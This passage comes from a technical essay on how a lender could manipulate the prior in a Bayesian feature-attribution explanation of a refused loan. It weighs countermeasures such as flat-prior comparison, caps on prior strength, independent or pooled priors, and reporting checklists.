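The easiest countermeasure is to print the result under a flat prior beside the official one, which needs no new queries. The applicant would see postcode at 0.10 and the debt ratio at 0.06 under the flat prior, and 0.033 and 0.06 under the bank's. This would have exposed the bank, because the applicant could see that the prior caused the reversal.

The bank could respond by choosing among batches. Sampling noise alone puts the debt ratio first in 19% of batches, so ten private attempts would give the bank an 87% chance of finding a batch in which both columns support it. Publishing both results therefore works much better if the applicant supplies part of the randomness, as in ExpProof.

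The measure also hurts honest providers, because in the same 19% of batches the flat-prior column would contradict a correct explanation. Providers should therefore also print each coefficient's standard error. Many applicants would still find two conflicting lists confusing. Sending the second list only to regulators and to applicants who appeal would avoid most of this confusion, but then many applicants wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

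For near-duplicate features, the flat-prior result is almost useless, because the split is so noisy that the bank can dismiss any disagreement as chance.

### A cap on the prior's strength

A regulator could cap λ at some multiple of k, which would limit the prior's share of the explanation. The bank couldn't get around this by misstating α, because the explanation depends only on the ratio of λ to k. The next table shows how each cap would affect the bank and an honest provider. The last column gives the excess error on fresh queries when all ten prior means are accurate. Without a prior, that error would be 0.0100.

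| Largest permitted λ | Prior's share | Postcode's prior mean must be below | Conflict with the queries (z) | Honest provider's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 67% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.0011 |
| k | 50% | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.0025 |
| k/2 | 33% | −0.02 | 2.2 | 0.0044 |
| k/10 | 9% | −0.34 | 4.2 | 0.0083 |

The third column gives the limit below which postcode ranks below the debt ratio, and z measures the conflict at that limit. A cap of k/2 would have stopped the bank's actual prior, since a mean of zero would leave postcode at 0.067. The bank could still reverse the ranking, but only by claiming that a worse postcode score lowers the risk of default. Under a cap of k/10, reversing the ranking would require an absurd claim.

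The same cap of k/10 removes most of the benefit of an honest prior. Accurate prior means then reduce the excess error by only 17%, compared with 89% at the strength the bank used. A cap around k/2 seems a reasonable compromise for this loan because it keeps more than half of the benefit and forces the bank to defend a prior that contradicts common sense. For other loans, the right cap would depend on how far apart the leading coefficients are.

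A cap can also miss manipulation involving near-duplicate features. The λ of 100 that moved postcode's credit to house prices is only k/10, so it passes even the strictest cap in the table. To prevent that, the regulator would have to apply the cap to the difference between the two features. Even an honest provider could then do very little to decide how to split the credit between them, which the queries can't determine either.

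### Priors from an independent party

Giving the choice of prior to someone else removes the motive for prior hacking, but the new prior isn't necessarily better. Suppose an independent body, without access to the bank's model, sets priors from the average behaviour of many lenders' models. If postcode has little effect in most of them, then even if nobody cheats, this applicant could get the same wrong ranking as from a global prior like G-LIME's.

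A prior mean of zero for every feature, as in plain LIME, would have been safer. With λ at 2,000, this prior shrinks the coefficient for postcode to 0.033 and the one for the debt ratio to 0.020. Both are too small, but postcode correctly ranks above the debt ratio.

If the independent party can query the model, it can get the prior right. But 5,000 queries for this applicant would take about 17 minutes at the speed of the BayLIME image experiments. They would also give such a precise flat-prior explanation that a prior would add little. The independent party is therefore more useful for approving the method of setting priors than for setting each one. The FDA takes a similar approach when companies ask experts to help decide how much to borrow. Before the exercise, it wants to discuss the plan with the company and wants the company to specify how it will question the experts.

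### One prior for a whole class of cases

If the bank had to use the same prior for all refusals of a certain kind, it couldn't tailor a prior to each applicant, and the regulator would have one prior to examine instead of thousands. This rule alone wouldn't have prevented the manipulation in the refused loan example, because a prior mean of zero for postcode suits the bank in every case.

If the bank also publishes its flat-prior results, the check becomes much stronger, because the regulator can average postcode's coefficient over many applicants and compare it with the prior mean. Suppose the coefficient's true average is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between applicants. Fifty files would give the average with a standard error of about 0.008, which would rule out a prior mean of zero.

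The files would also show how strong the prior should be. The FDA describes hierarchical models for subgroups of patients, which pull each subgroup's result toward the overall average. For loans, the same method would set λ to one over the variance of postcode's coefficient between applicants, here 1/0.05² or 400. With that λ, postcode would still be at 0.071, above the debt ratio, even if the bank kept its false mean of zero. The bank's λ of 2,000 implies that postcode's coefficient has a standard deviation of only 0.022 between applicants, and fifty files would be enough to test that as well.

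Like any global prior, pooling works least well for unusual applicants. The FDA warns that pooling suits subgroups only when there is no advance reason to expect them to respond differently. Its example of such a reason is a cancer drug aimed at patients with a particular molecule. If the model relies on postcode mainly in one district, a regulator should treat that district as a separate class, even though this leaves fewer files for estimating its average.

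### Reporting checklists

A checklist takes honest providers very little effort to complete, but it works only if it includes a question about the prior. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, as a suggestion to authors and reviewers rather than an agreed standard. Its items include the model and output, the perturbations, the number of samples, random seeds, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. No item covers a prior on the coefficients. The bank could complete all ten truthfully without mentioning its prior expectation that postcode had no effect, and that prior would even improve the stability figure.

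One checklist item, a sanity check, might have raised suspicion by accident. It can involve replacing the model's weights with random ones to see whether the explanation changes. In Sarpong and Commey's example of a credit-risk report, the similarity between the two explanations is below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that they have the same proportions. Suppose the randomised model's output is flat near the applicant and the bank keeps the same prior. The new explanation is then just the prior, shrunk by a third, and its similarity to the bank's original explanation is at least 0.87. A reviewer would rightly ask why the explanation depends so little on the model. But the similarity would be even higher with an accurate prior, reaching 1 if the original queries confirmed it exactly, so the check detects whether a prior is strong, not whether it is false.

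For Bayesian explainers, the checklist should also require providers to report μ0 for every feature, λ and α, where these values came from, when they fixed them, how many other priors they tried, and the explanation they get with a flat prior. An honest provider already has this information and could write it down in a few minutes. Providers could still lie about how many priors they tried, but a false statement to a regulator is easier to punish than a choice that nobody asked about.
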